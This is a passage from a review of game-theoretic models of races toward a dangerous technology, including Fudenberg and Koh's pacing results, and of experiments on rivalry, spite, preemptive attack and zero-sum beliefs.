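The leader in the second column is likely to win anyway and has little reason to gamble. The laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but can raise it to 38 per cent by racing. A clear lead therefore removes the problem of trust but may create another problem, a laggard desperate enough to race. Restraint is easier in every case when the winner's advantage is smaller. When *W* is 0.7 and the rivals are level, both are certain to race only if *C* is below 0.8, and both are certain to pause if it is above 5.9.

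The laggard's behaviour is less settled than the table suggests. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a laggard is more tempted to race the further it falls behind, because it has less to lose by gambling. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found instead, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a laggard with little capability waits, and that the danger comes from a highly adversarial laggard close behind the leader.

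Polborn's cautious players, for whom ruin is ten times as bad as victory is good, correspond to a *C* of 10 with *W* at 1. With those values, two equally capable states would both pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues, whereas the risk of catastrophe was 42 per cent in the steeper of Polborn's two examples. The results differ mainly because safety affects strength differently in the two models. In Polborn's example, strength is proportional to risk, so a player who takes no risk has no chance of winning against one who takes any. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses keeps its existing capability and still has an 18 per cent chance of winning against an equally capable state that races. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the technology, particularly on how much useful work a developer can do safely.

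In this model, a government's choice depends on what it believes *C* to be. If it thinks loss of control would be only slightly worse than defeat, it will race, however great the real danger is.

### Keeping pace with safety

A technology that is dangerous to develop today may be less so once safety research has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time), which may grow as the firm gets further above the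 threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. They describe an alternative to racing, which they call pacing. Two equally capable firms at the threshold both advance at speed *g*, as fast as safety allows. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, unless safety is so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting.

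Their first theorem compares the hazard with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not. (The theorem applies to equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the hazard varies, an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard takes its place.)

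The lower cutoff comes from comparing two futures in which the firms stay level. If both race, profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace themselves, so racing together is better only if the hazard is smaller than that. The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the hazard for a while.

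If the hazard above the threshold is constant, *g* is 0.5 and α is 2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 when β is 1. When β is 1.8, so that each firm's progress does the other much more harm, they are 0.1 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.3, which means a 26 per cent chance of disaster per unit of time, the firms with the milder rivalry can only race, while those with the fiercer rivalry could pace. Greater rivalry widens the range of hazards in which pacing is possible and leaves the upper limit of racing unchanged. This is a reading of the theorem's formulas, not a claim that Fudenberg and Koh make.

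The logic is the same as in the hockey helmet example. When a rival's progress cancels most of the benefit of a firm's own, the firms gain little by advancing together, so they give up little by slowing down together. The upper cutoff does not change because a firm cannot undo the harm from a racing rival by slowing down. As β approaches α, profit depends almost entirely on the lead, which makes the firm much like a player who seeks rank. Such firms can still pace, because disaster would end the profits they earn when neither leads. In the worked example, two players at *w* = 1 had nothing to gain from an agreement because joint ruin and joint safety were both ties. Both pairs compete about as fiercely as they can, but they value survival differently.

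In the middle range, pacing is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing.

### What separates the models

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, and Roussel and colleagues, each developer chooses only once. Developers therefore cannot retaliate against a rival that cheats, so restraint has to be worthwhile without that threat. Fudenberg and Koh showed that when firms can retaliate, and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, two firms that are level with each other can keep pacing if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Each keeps pacing because the other threatens to race forever after any departure.

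But their race has no finish line. A firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up later if the leader waits. If the first to arrive wins for good, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a cheater may have won before anyone can retaliate. How far one can rely on repeated choice therefore depends on whether a temporary lead becomes permanent.

The models also differ in how much of the harm from a catastrophe each developer takes into account. Everyone suffers in a catastrophe in all of them, but the laboratories in Gan's model consider only their own lost stakes, and the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted losses to society. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would count much more of the damage than a firm would, so the results for firms are a poor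 guide to states. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes riskier when the danger depends on the eventual loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because safety is then a public good and each side can leave some of it to the other.

Visibility matters most when restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy it, after a lag *L*. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. Pacing remains impossible if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can be sustained at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the earlier hazard of 0.7 and discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.20 units of time for mild rivals (β = 1) and 0.35 for fierce ones (β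 = 1.8), so neither pair could tolerate much secrecy in this example.

A companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms that advance until they stop, and cannot restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will do the same. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. At intermediate levels of trust that the rival is rational, faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately.

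These results can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two concern different facts. A laboratory that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but one that learns its rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. Monitoring would often reveal both facts, though an inspector could in principle confirm that a rival is keeping to an agreed speed without disclosing how advanced its work is.

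## How much will people give up to stay ahead of others?

In the worked example with two developers, a rivalry weight *w* above 2/7 turned an easy agreement into a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were invented, but the threshold gives a scale for judging how competitive real people are. Economists and psychologists have long offered people choices between having more and having more than somebody else, and each choice puts a bound on *w*. For example, if only the two payoffs matter to someone who gives up 1 to take 4 away from another person, their *w* must be at least 0.25.

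### More money or a higher rank

In *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so they could buy twice as much in the second. About half chose the first.

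With incomes in thousands of dollars, the first world is the better choice when 50 − 25*w* exceeds 100 − 200*w*, that is, when *w* is above 2/7. By coincidence, this is also the threshold in the worked example, so if the formula correctly describes the respondents' reasons, half of them would have been competitive enough to race.

People who say they would give up a second $50,000 to stay ahead of others may not be strongly rivalrous, because the second $50,000 matters less to most people than the first. They might also want a high relative income only for what it buys, such as a house near a good school, and not for the rank itself.

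The question also gave respondents no way to choose equality. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, argued that this design produced the result. Macko (2025), in *Greed and Social Preferences*, reports that people looked much less positional when Celse added a world in which everyone had the same amount.

A larger survey suggests that people still want a lead after this correction, at least in income. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, gave a sample of Americans a three-way choice and received 1,119 complete answers. In one version, respondents could earn $4,000 a month while others averaged $4,600, earn $3,400 while others averaged $2,800, or earn $3,400 like everyone else. Across all versions, 43 per cent chose the lead, 32 per cent the highest income and 25 per cent equality. In the version above, the lead cost 15 per cent of income, compared with half in Solnick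 and Hemenway, but others' incomes also varied less, so choosing it still implies a *w* above 1/3. The lead also paid respondents the same as equality, and differed from it only in that everyone else was poorer.

People who chose equality over the highest income may have wanted fairness or hated being behind. Either way, they resemble the envious developer in the worked example, and a limit that leaves both sides level would suit them. People who want the lead for its own sake are likely to resist such a limit.

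*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question, with "no preference" as an allowed answer. About 33 per cent chose €3,000 a month in a world where others got €2,000 over €4,000 a month in a world where others got €6,000. The share who chose to be ahead of others was 25 per cent for leisure and 16 per cent for debt. Respondents who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose to be ahead on every item except debt, which is some evidence that the answers reflect a concern with standing. Two French surveys broadly support the American original. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) found results mostly consistent with it, and *Consuming more or consuming more than the others?* (Grolleau, Lakhal and Mzoughi) confirmed it in part.

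The pattern may be stronger where people are better off. On average, farmers in northern Ethiopia showed no concern for relative income. Among Mageli's respondents, 45 per cent chose to be ahead of others when all the incomes on offer were high, compared with 40 per cent when they were low.

The answers also depend heavily on what is at stake. In Mageli's survey, 55 per cent chose to be ahead of others in scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which matter largely because applicants compete with one another. Only about a quarter did so for houses or holidays. Safety ranks lower still. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a finding from Solnick and Hemenway's *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005) that health and safety were among the least positional of a wide range of goods. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson,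 Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) found that, in a random sample of Swedes, income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, most respondents wanted everyone to have the same health, but they became more competitive when a health question concerned physical appearance.

These results bear on whether players take any comfort in a rival's ruin, which the worked example left open. Respondents who want to out-earn their neighbours but do not mind if a neighbour's car is safer seem to apply a high *w* to prizes and a low one to physical harm. Frank had such people in mind when he argued that competitors could gain from a common safety rule. However, none of these surveys asked about dying alongside one's rivals. Less reassuringly, Solnick and Hemenway found that people made positional choices more often about public goods, such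 as neighbourhood playgrounds, than about private ones, and a country's lead in technology is closer to a public good.

### How many people are competitive?

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight that a person habitually gives to other people's outcomes. One common questionnaire, which Paul Van Lange and colleagues used in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (1997), asks people to divide points nine times between themselves and an unknown other. Each time they have three options, such as these:

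| Option | Own points | Other's points |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 480 | 480 |
| Individualist | 540 | 280 |
| Competitive | 480 | 80 |

Someone who makes the same kind of choice at least six times out of nine is classified as that type. A competitor gives up 60 points to deprive the other person of 200, which is worthwhile only if *w*, the weight they put on the other person's loss relative to their own, is above 0.3.

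Wing Tung Au and Jessica Kwong reviewed 47 studies of social value orientation in 2004. On average, 46 per cent of participants were prosocial, 38 per cent were individualists and 12 per cent were competitors. In a meta-analysis of 82 studies, Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman (2009) found a correlation of about 0.3 between a more prosocial orientation and cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation was weaker when participants played for real money.

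About one person in eight is a competitor when dividing points, while between a third and a half of survey respondents gave up income for a lead, although the implied *w* is similar in both cases. The gap probably arises because survey respondents choose a world in which others are already poorer, whereas people dividing points take them from a particular person. Many people who would enjoy a lead are reluctant to create one that way. Points also carry little prestige. Developers in a race fall between the two cases, since they build something of their own and their rivals suffer as a result.

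The prosocial option in the questionnaire is both more equal and larger in total than the others, so choosing it does not show which of these a person wants. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin separated the two in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). In one of their games, a participant could leave both players with 400 units or raise the other player to 750 at no cost. Sixty-nine per cent chose the increase, which people who mainly wanted equality or rank would have refused. When the same increase cost the participant 25 units, about half still paid.

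Those who paid have a negative *w*, because they gave up money to let someone else get ahead. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about raising the total, and especially about helping whoever has least, than about reducing differences. Participants were also less willing to sacrifice for someone who had behaved selfishly towards them. The sums were only a few dollars, and about two dozen people played the version with the free increase. Nearly a third of them denied the other player the increase, though allowing it would have cost them nothing.

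### Paying to make others worse off

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested spite in *Are people willing to pay to reduce others' incomes?* (2001). Participants in groups of four first won money by betting, and some received an arbitrary advantage. Each could then pay to "burn" the others' money anonymously, at a price of 2 to 25 per cent of the amount destroyed. About 62 per cent did so. They burned more from those who had more, but many, particularly the disadvantaged, also seemed to care whether a person deserved the money. Some of the burning may therefore reflect resentment of an unfair advantage rather than a wish to be on top.

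The prices in this experiment were also too low to show whether most people's *w* is above the 2/7 threshold. Someone who burns at a price of 2 per cent needs a *w* of only 0.02, and even at the highest price 0.25 is enough. The 62 per cent therefore shows only that mild spite is common.

In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed the difference in wealth by giving two players equal amounts. Each could destroy some of the other's money but gained nothing by it. They rarely did so when the victim would know who was responsible. When a random device also destroyed money, so nobody could tell an attack from bad luck, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions. Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann later ran a version that people played only once, in which a player with 10 units could pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's. About a tenth did so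 openly and about a quarter in secret.

| Choice | Smallest *w* that explains it | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard survey: half the income, but ahead | 0.29 | about 50% |
| Mageli: 15% less income, but ahead | 0.33 | 43% |
| Behringer and colleagues: 25% less income, but ahead | 0.25 | 33% |
| Competitive answers on social value orientation | 0.30 | 12% |
| Zizzo and Oswald: burning any money | 0.02 to 0.25, depending on price | 62% |
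| Abbink and Herrmann: secret destruction | 0.20 | about 25% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, since survey respondents had no money at stake and the experiments used small sums. But they suggest that *w* varies widely between people, and that the same person may act on a different *w* when someone is watching. In the models of races, secrecy mattered because it delayed retaliation. Abbink and Sadrieh's result suggests that secrecy may also make people less reluctant to do harm.

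Unlike these experiments, *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), by Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval, offered participants rank itself. They worked for a flat wage, so ranking higher earned them no extra money. Average effort still rose when people learned how they ranked. But some participants also paid to sabotage others' work or to inflate their own results, and the opportunity for sabotage sharply reduced performance. This is good evidence for the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that people want rank for its own sake. It also shows that publishing a ranking can lead some people to harm others just to rank higher.

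Some people will pay to hurt those who cooperate, as Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found among students in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). The students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one helped the group but cost the contributor 0.6. After each round, members could pay 1 token to make another member lose 3.

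Punishing people who contribute little can keep cooperation going, and participants in every city punished low contributors. Some also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but common in Muscat and Athens. It was more common where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from fewer than 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

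A price of one third would normally imply a *w* above 1/3, but much of this punishment was probably revenge. Participants did not know who had punished them, but a low contributor could reasonably suspect the high contributors. The finding is therefore weak evidence about rank. It matters more for the fifth premise, because agreements on dangerous technology may depend on penalties for cheating, and penalties help little if cheats can use them against those who comply.

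### Helping one's own side

Rivals over technology usually belong to groups, and many of them have never met. In *With whom, and about what, do we compare?*, Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021) expected people to care most about being ahead of friends and colleagues, but more respondents wanted to be ahead of an anonymous person in society.

People can want their group to stay ahead of another even when the division between the groups is meaningless. Henri Tajfel and colleagues reported the best-known demonstration in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by whether they preferred the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group, and could not give anything to himself.

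On one of the scales, a boy could choose anything from 7 points for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other group, up to 19 and 25. Each step up the scale gave his own side 1 more point and the other side 2 more. A boy who wanted the most for his own group, or the most in total, should have chosen the top. Many were drawn towards the bottom, where their own side got less but stayed ahead. Under the formula for rivalry, moving down the scale is worthwhile only if *w* is above 0.5. Most boys did not go all the way to the bottom, and fairness also influenced their choices, so the result shows that they valued a lead, but not that they cared about nothing else.

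On a scale like this, a boy who favours his own side also chooses the gap between the two sides. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that separates helping one's own group from harming the other, and described it in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008). Two groups of three play, and each person has 10 tokens. A player gets 2 units for each token kept. Each token put in the first pool gives 1 unit to every member of the player's group. Each token put in the second pool does the same, but also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group.

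Anyone who has decided to contribute can therefore harm the other group at no extra cost. Anyone whose *w* towards the other group is even slightly above zero should put every contribution into the second pool, but participants put almost all of theirs into the first. When group members talked among themselves before the game, they became more willing to help each other but no more willing to harm the other group.

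When people can choose between helping their own group and harming a rival one, they clearly prefer to help their own. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) found much the same among supporters of rival football clubs and political parties, who were generally reluctant to actively harm the other side unless they saw it as immoral. Greater enmity did make people less willing to help the other side, and that unwillingness could be enough to stop two states from sharing safety research, for example.

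The first pool, which lets people help their own group without harming the other, may not always exist. In Bornstein's earlier version of the game, a person could help the group only by harming the other one, and people did contribute. An observer might have mistaken their loyalty for hatred. Whether a technology resembles the old game or the new one depends partly on what else is available. A government that can protect its citizens only with a weapon that threatens its neighbours may build one without any wish to be ahead of them. A vaccine stockpile or a safer reactor would let it act on the same loyalty without harming anyone.

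### From students to leaders

All these results come from small stakes or none, and there is some evidence that people are less willing to pay to harm others when the stakes are higher. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer pays to hurt the proposer. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), with sums from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was many months' wages. Rejections of low offers fell almost to zero at the highest stakes. If *w* were constant, the size of the sum would make no difference, because the cost of rejecting and the harm to the proposer both grow in proportion to it. The fall suggests that people become less rivalrous, or less concerned with fairness, when rejecting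 an offer costs them more.

Student samples may make people look more competitive than they are, since Van Lange and colleagues found that older people were more often prosocial. Experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to do what they think the experiment is about, probably also exaggerates rivalry in the burning experiments. People whose only possible action is to destroy a stranger's money may do it partly because they can do nothing else. Celse's third option and Halevy's first pool both reduced apparent rivalry by giving people something else to choose. Experiments may exaggerate kindness in the same way. When John List (2007) let people take money from a stranger as well as give it, far fewer gave anything.

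A low average *w* would offer little reassurance if one reckless developer could ruin everyone. Suppose five developers are each run by one person drawn at random from a population in which 12 per cent are competitors. The chance that at least one of the five is a competitor is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 per cent. If competitors are more likely to become leaders, so that their share trebles to 36 per cent, the chance rises to 89 per cent.

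A competitor won't necessarily race if ruin is bad enough, but the possibility of facing one also affects everyone else. In the first version of the worked example, a developer with a *w* of 0.2 had to be about 68 per cent sure that the other would hold back. This developer's only doubt might be that the other is a competitor who is bound to race. In that case, a 12 per cent share of competitors leaves the developer 88 per cent sure, which is enough to hold back, while a 36 per cent share leaves the developer 64 per cent sure, which is slightly too low. Selection for competitiveness could therefore start a race between two people who aren't competitors.

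It is unclear how strongly real organisations select for rivalry. Ambition is a separate trait, and it may be more useful for getting to the top. Among Macko's 137 participants, greedier people chose equality less often, but they shifted towards the highest absolute outcome as well as towards being ahead. In *The distributional preferences of an elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues compared students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful positions, with a broad sample of Americans. The law students were more selfish and cared more about the size of the total than about equality. A selfish leader who wants a large total is a good candidate for a deal that avoids a catastrophe, and a much better one than a leader who wants to win.

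Leaders such as heads of government and chief executives also routinely choose on behalf of others, which may make them more competitive than they would be for themselves. When Mageli asked people to choose for an imaginary grandchild, 46 per cent preferred the lead in income, compared with 39 per cent of those who chose for themselves. One possible explanation is that people are embarrassed to act on envy, and choosing for someone else gives them an excuse.

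## Do people race because they want to win or because they fear losing?

A government may race because it wants a lead or because it fears what a rival would do with one. Hobbes called these motives glory and diffidence. Inspections can reassure a frightened government, but one that wants to dominate would see proof that its rival has stopped as a chance to pull ahead. Schelling's advice to buy a distrustful partner a padlock would therefore help with a frightened government but could be disastrous with one that wants to dominate.

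Inspection does not remove every kind of fear, either. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three problems, using Sparta and Athens as an example. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the rival is like, such as whether the leaders of Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. Misperception is a mistaken view of what the rival does, such as Sparta blaming those leaders for a junior commander's aggression. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about how the rival sees things. Athens might build ships expecting Sparta to think them normal, while Sparta sees them as a threat. An inspector can count ships, which helps most with misperception, but can't observe intentions.

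### Striking first

An experiment can separate fear from spite by letting a player attack and varying whether the opponent can attack too. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each participant in a pair 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, destroyed 1,000 yen of the other's money and disabled the other's button. Pressing never earned anything, so the likely motives were spite, meaning a player preferred 1,400 yen against the other's 500 to a tie at 1,500, or fear that the other would press first.

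Half the participants attacked in the first version of the experiment. In a second version, where only one player in each game had a working button, 1 of the 26 players who could attack did. Those 26 could have attacked out of spite without any risk of being attacked themselves, so fear probably explains most of the attacks in the first version.

Even a fairly small risk of being attacked can make it worthwhile to attack first. Suppose a player who cares only about money expects the other to press with probability *q*, and expects an even chance of being faster if both press. Holding back costs 1,000*q* on average and pressing costs 100 + 450*q*, so pressing is better once *q* exceeds about 18 per cent. Half the players did press, so the fear was justified, even though very few attacked when they had nothing to fear.

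An attack on a harmless opponent requires a rivalry weight *w* of only 0.1, so one in 26 is a surprisingly low rate. Far more people burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, but some of them were reacting to unfair advantages. The sample of 26 was small, however, and the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent. That range includes the 12 per cent of people classed as competitors in studies of social value orientation.

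Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the two-sided version with 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. Only 19 per cent attacked. By the same calculation, the smaller loss raises the threshold for a fearful attack from an 18 to a 33 per cent chance that the opponent will attack. It also doubles the *w* that a spiteful attack requires, so the lower rate does not favour either explanation. This time the players who attacked out of fear were wrong on average, because 19 per cent is below the 33 per cent threshold.

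After the game, the students rated how much they had worried that their partner would press first. On a seven-point scale, the rating was 5.5 for attackers and 3.7 for everyone else. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would be happier with mutual restraint than with a successful attack, 12 would be equally happy with either, and 5 preferred the attack. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi counted only those five as spiteful. That may be too few, because fear is a more respectable motive to admit to than spite, and the 12 who would be as happy with 900 yen from an attack as with 1,000 from mutual restraint may have enjoyed ending up ahead of their partner.

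In both studies, the researchers also sorted participants into groups by their taste in paintings, as Tajfel had claimed to do. Participants attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other group, so the labels did not make them more afraid of its members.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studies a threat that lasts for many rounds. Two players build up earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four treatments to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of participants in that game struck, although some pairs built up enough trust to stay at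 peace.

Abbink and colleagues then let players arm themselves. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. The player with more rockets could pay 1.50 dollars to deactivate the other. If they had equal numbers, a strike destroyed both. Nobody could profit from a strike, so players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would neither arm nor attack.

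Players struck much less often when they couldn't see each other's rockets, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowledge of a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. They struck far more often when one started half a rocket ahead. Fear of an imminent attack does not easily explain this, because a leader who buys a rocket every round can never fall behind. But staying ahead costs $1 a round and a single strike costs $1.50, so the leader may strike to save money, to stop worrying or to win, and the experiment does not show which. Players fought less when they earned their money by trading with each other.

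### Fear of being weaker later

A state may also attack because it expects to be at a rival's mercy later. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) isolates this fear in a game. Two players divide a sum of 1, and later a second sum of 1. The rising player proposes each division, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player *C*, and the winner takes 2. The declining player wins with probability *P* in the first stage and is less likely to win in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so neither player needs to forestall an attack.

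Even if the rising player offers the whole of the first sum, it will be the stronger player once the declining player has accepted, and will have no reason to give up any of the second sum. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining player, who does better to fight immediately if 2*P* − *C* is greater than 1. With *P* at 0.8 and *C* at 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3 to the declining player and 0.1 to the rising one. Both would be better off if the rising player could bind itself to hand over 1.4 in total and keep 0.6, but the declining player can't rely on that promise without enforcement.

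The experiment only partly supported the theory. Participants fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise, but the differences were smaller than the theory predicted. They also fought less when they could send messages or played the same partner repeatedly. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated wars, but only if the first offer was generous.

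A laggard may race, or sabotage a leader, because it fears the leader will impose terms once its technology works. To ease that fear, the laggard needs a credible promise about how the leader will use its advantage, such as a binding agreement to share the benefits. Proof that the leader is cautious today does not help much.

### Racing for a prize

In the button experiments, attackers gained only safety and a lead over the victim. Most technology races also have a prize, and spite may be more common when people can hurt a rival while trying to win. *Spite vs. risk* compares two explanations for why people bid too much in auctions, spite and a dislike of risk. The two predict different bids in a second-price all-pay auction, in which the loser pays their own bid and the winner pays the loser's. Spite explained the bids in that auction better, and the bids were also consistent with a separate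 measure of the participants' spite. This auction resembles a race more than the button game does, because both sides spend money and only one gets the prize.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired each with a rival, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The players acted as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, a company chose Safe, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth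 £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. The table gives one company's expected total if each company sticks to one choice throughout, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

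| Own choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, the choices form an assurance game. But companies could change course between rounds, and a single Unsafe move against an always-safe rival was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move would earn about 103 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. So even a player with no wish to hurt anyone had good reason to play Unsafe once, and to suspect that the rival would too.

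Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The researchers later added a 10 per cent treatment, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

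The other findings came from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation with new data. The clearest is that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after a rival chose Unsafe.

The finding about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, participants who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

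Neither pattern reveals a motive. Someone who copies a rival's Unsafe move may be afraid of losing, angry, or keen to win £2. The prize was far larger than anything a company could earn from the rounds, so wanting the money would also lead a company that had fallen behind to take risks.

The risk in this experiment was also private. Only a winner or a company that tied could suffer the setback, and it never reduced the rival's earnings. A company that stayed safe and lost kept what it had earned in the rounds, however reckless its rival had been. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a company can even do better by deliberately staying half a step behind, because the company in second place cannot suffer the setback. A technology that could ruin everyone would endanger the loser too, so the experiment does not test whether people would race towards a shared catastrophe. Experiments on the collective-risk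 dilemma, in which a group must jointly pay enough to reach a target or risk losing everything, come closer to that.

### Believing that a rival's gain must be a loss

People may also race without malice or fear of attack because they think that whatever a rival gains, they will lose. Suppose a developer cares only about her own payoff but believes that every unit her rival gains will eventually reduce it by *b* units. She will act as if she were maximising her own payoff minus *b* times the rival's, which is the formula for rivalry with *b* in place of *w*. In the worked example with two developers, a *b* above 2/7 would make her race whatever the other did. She would behave just as a status-seeker would, but evidence that her belief was wrong could change her mind, whereas a status-seeker may know all the facts and still want to be first.

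Zero-sum beliefs are common even about trade, where both sides normally gain. In *Win–Win Denial* (2022), Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil described simple purchases and swaps and asked participants whether each party was better off afterwards. Participants often denied that both were, and thought buyers benefited less often than sellers did. This seems to be partly because people confuse wealth with money, so a buyer who has less cash looks poorer, and partly because they forget that people buy things for a reason. Participants were less likely to deny the mutual gain when the description mentioned the parties' reasons, which suggests that at least part of the belief is an error that better information can correct.

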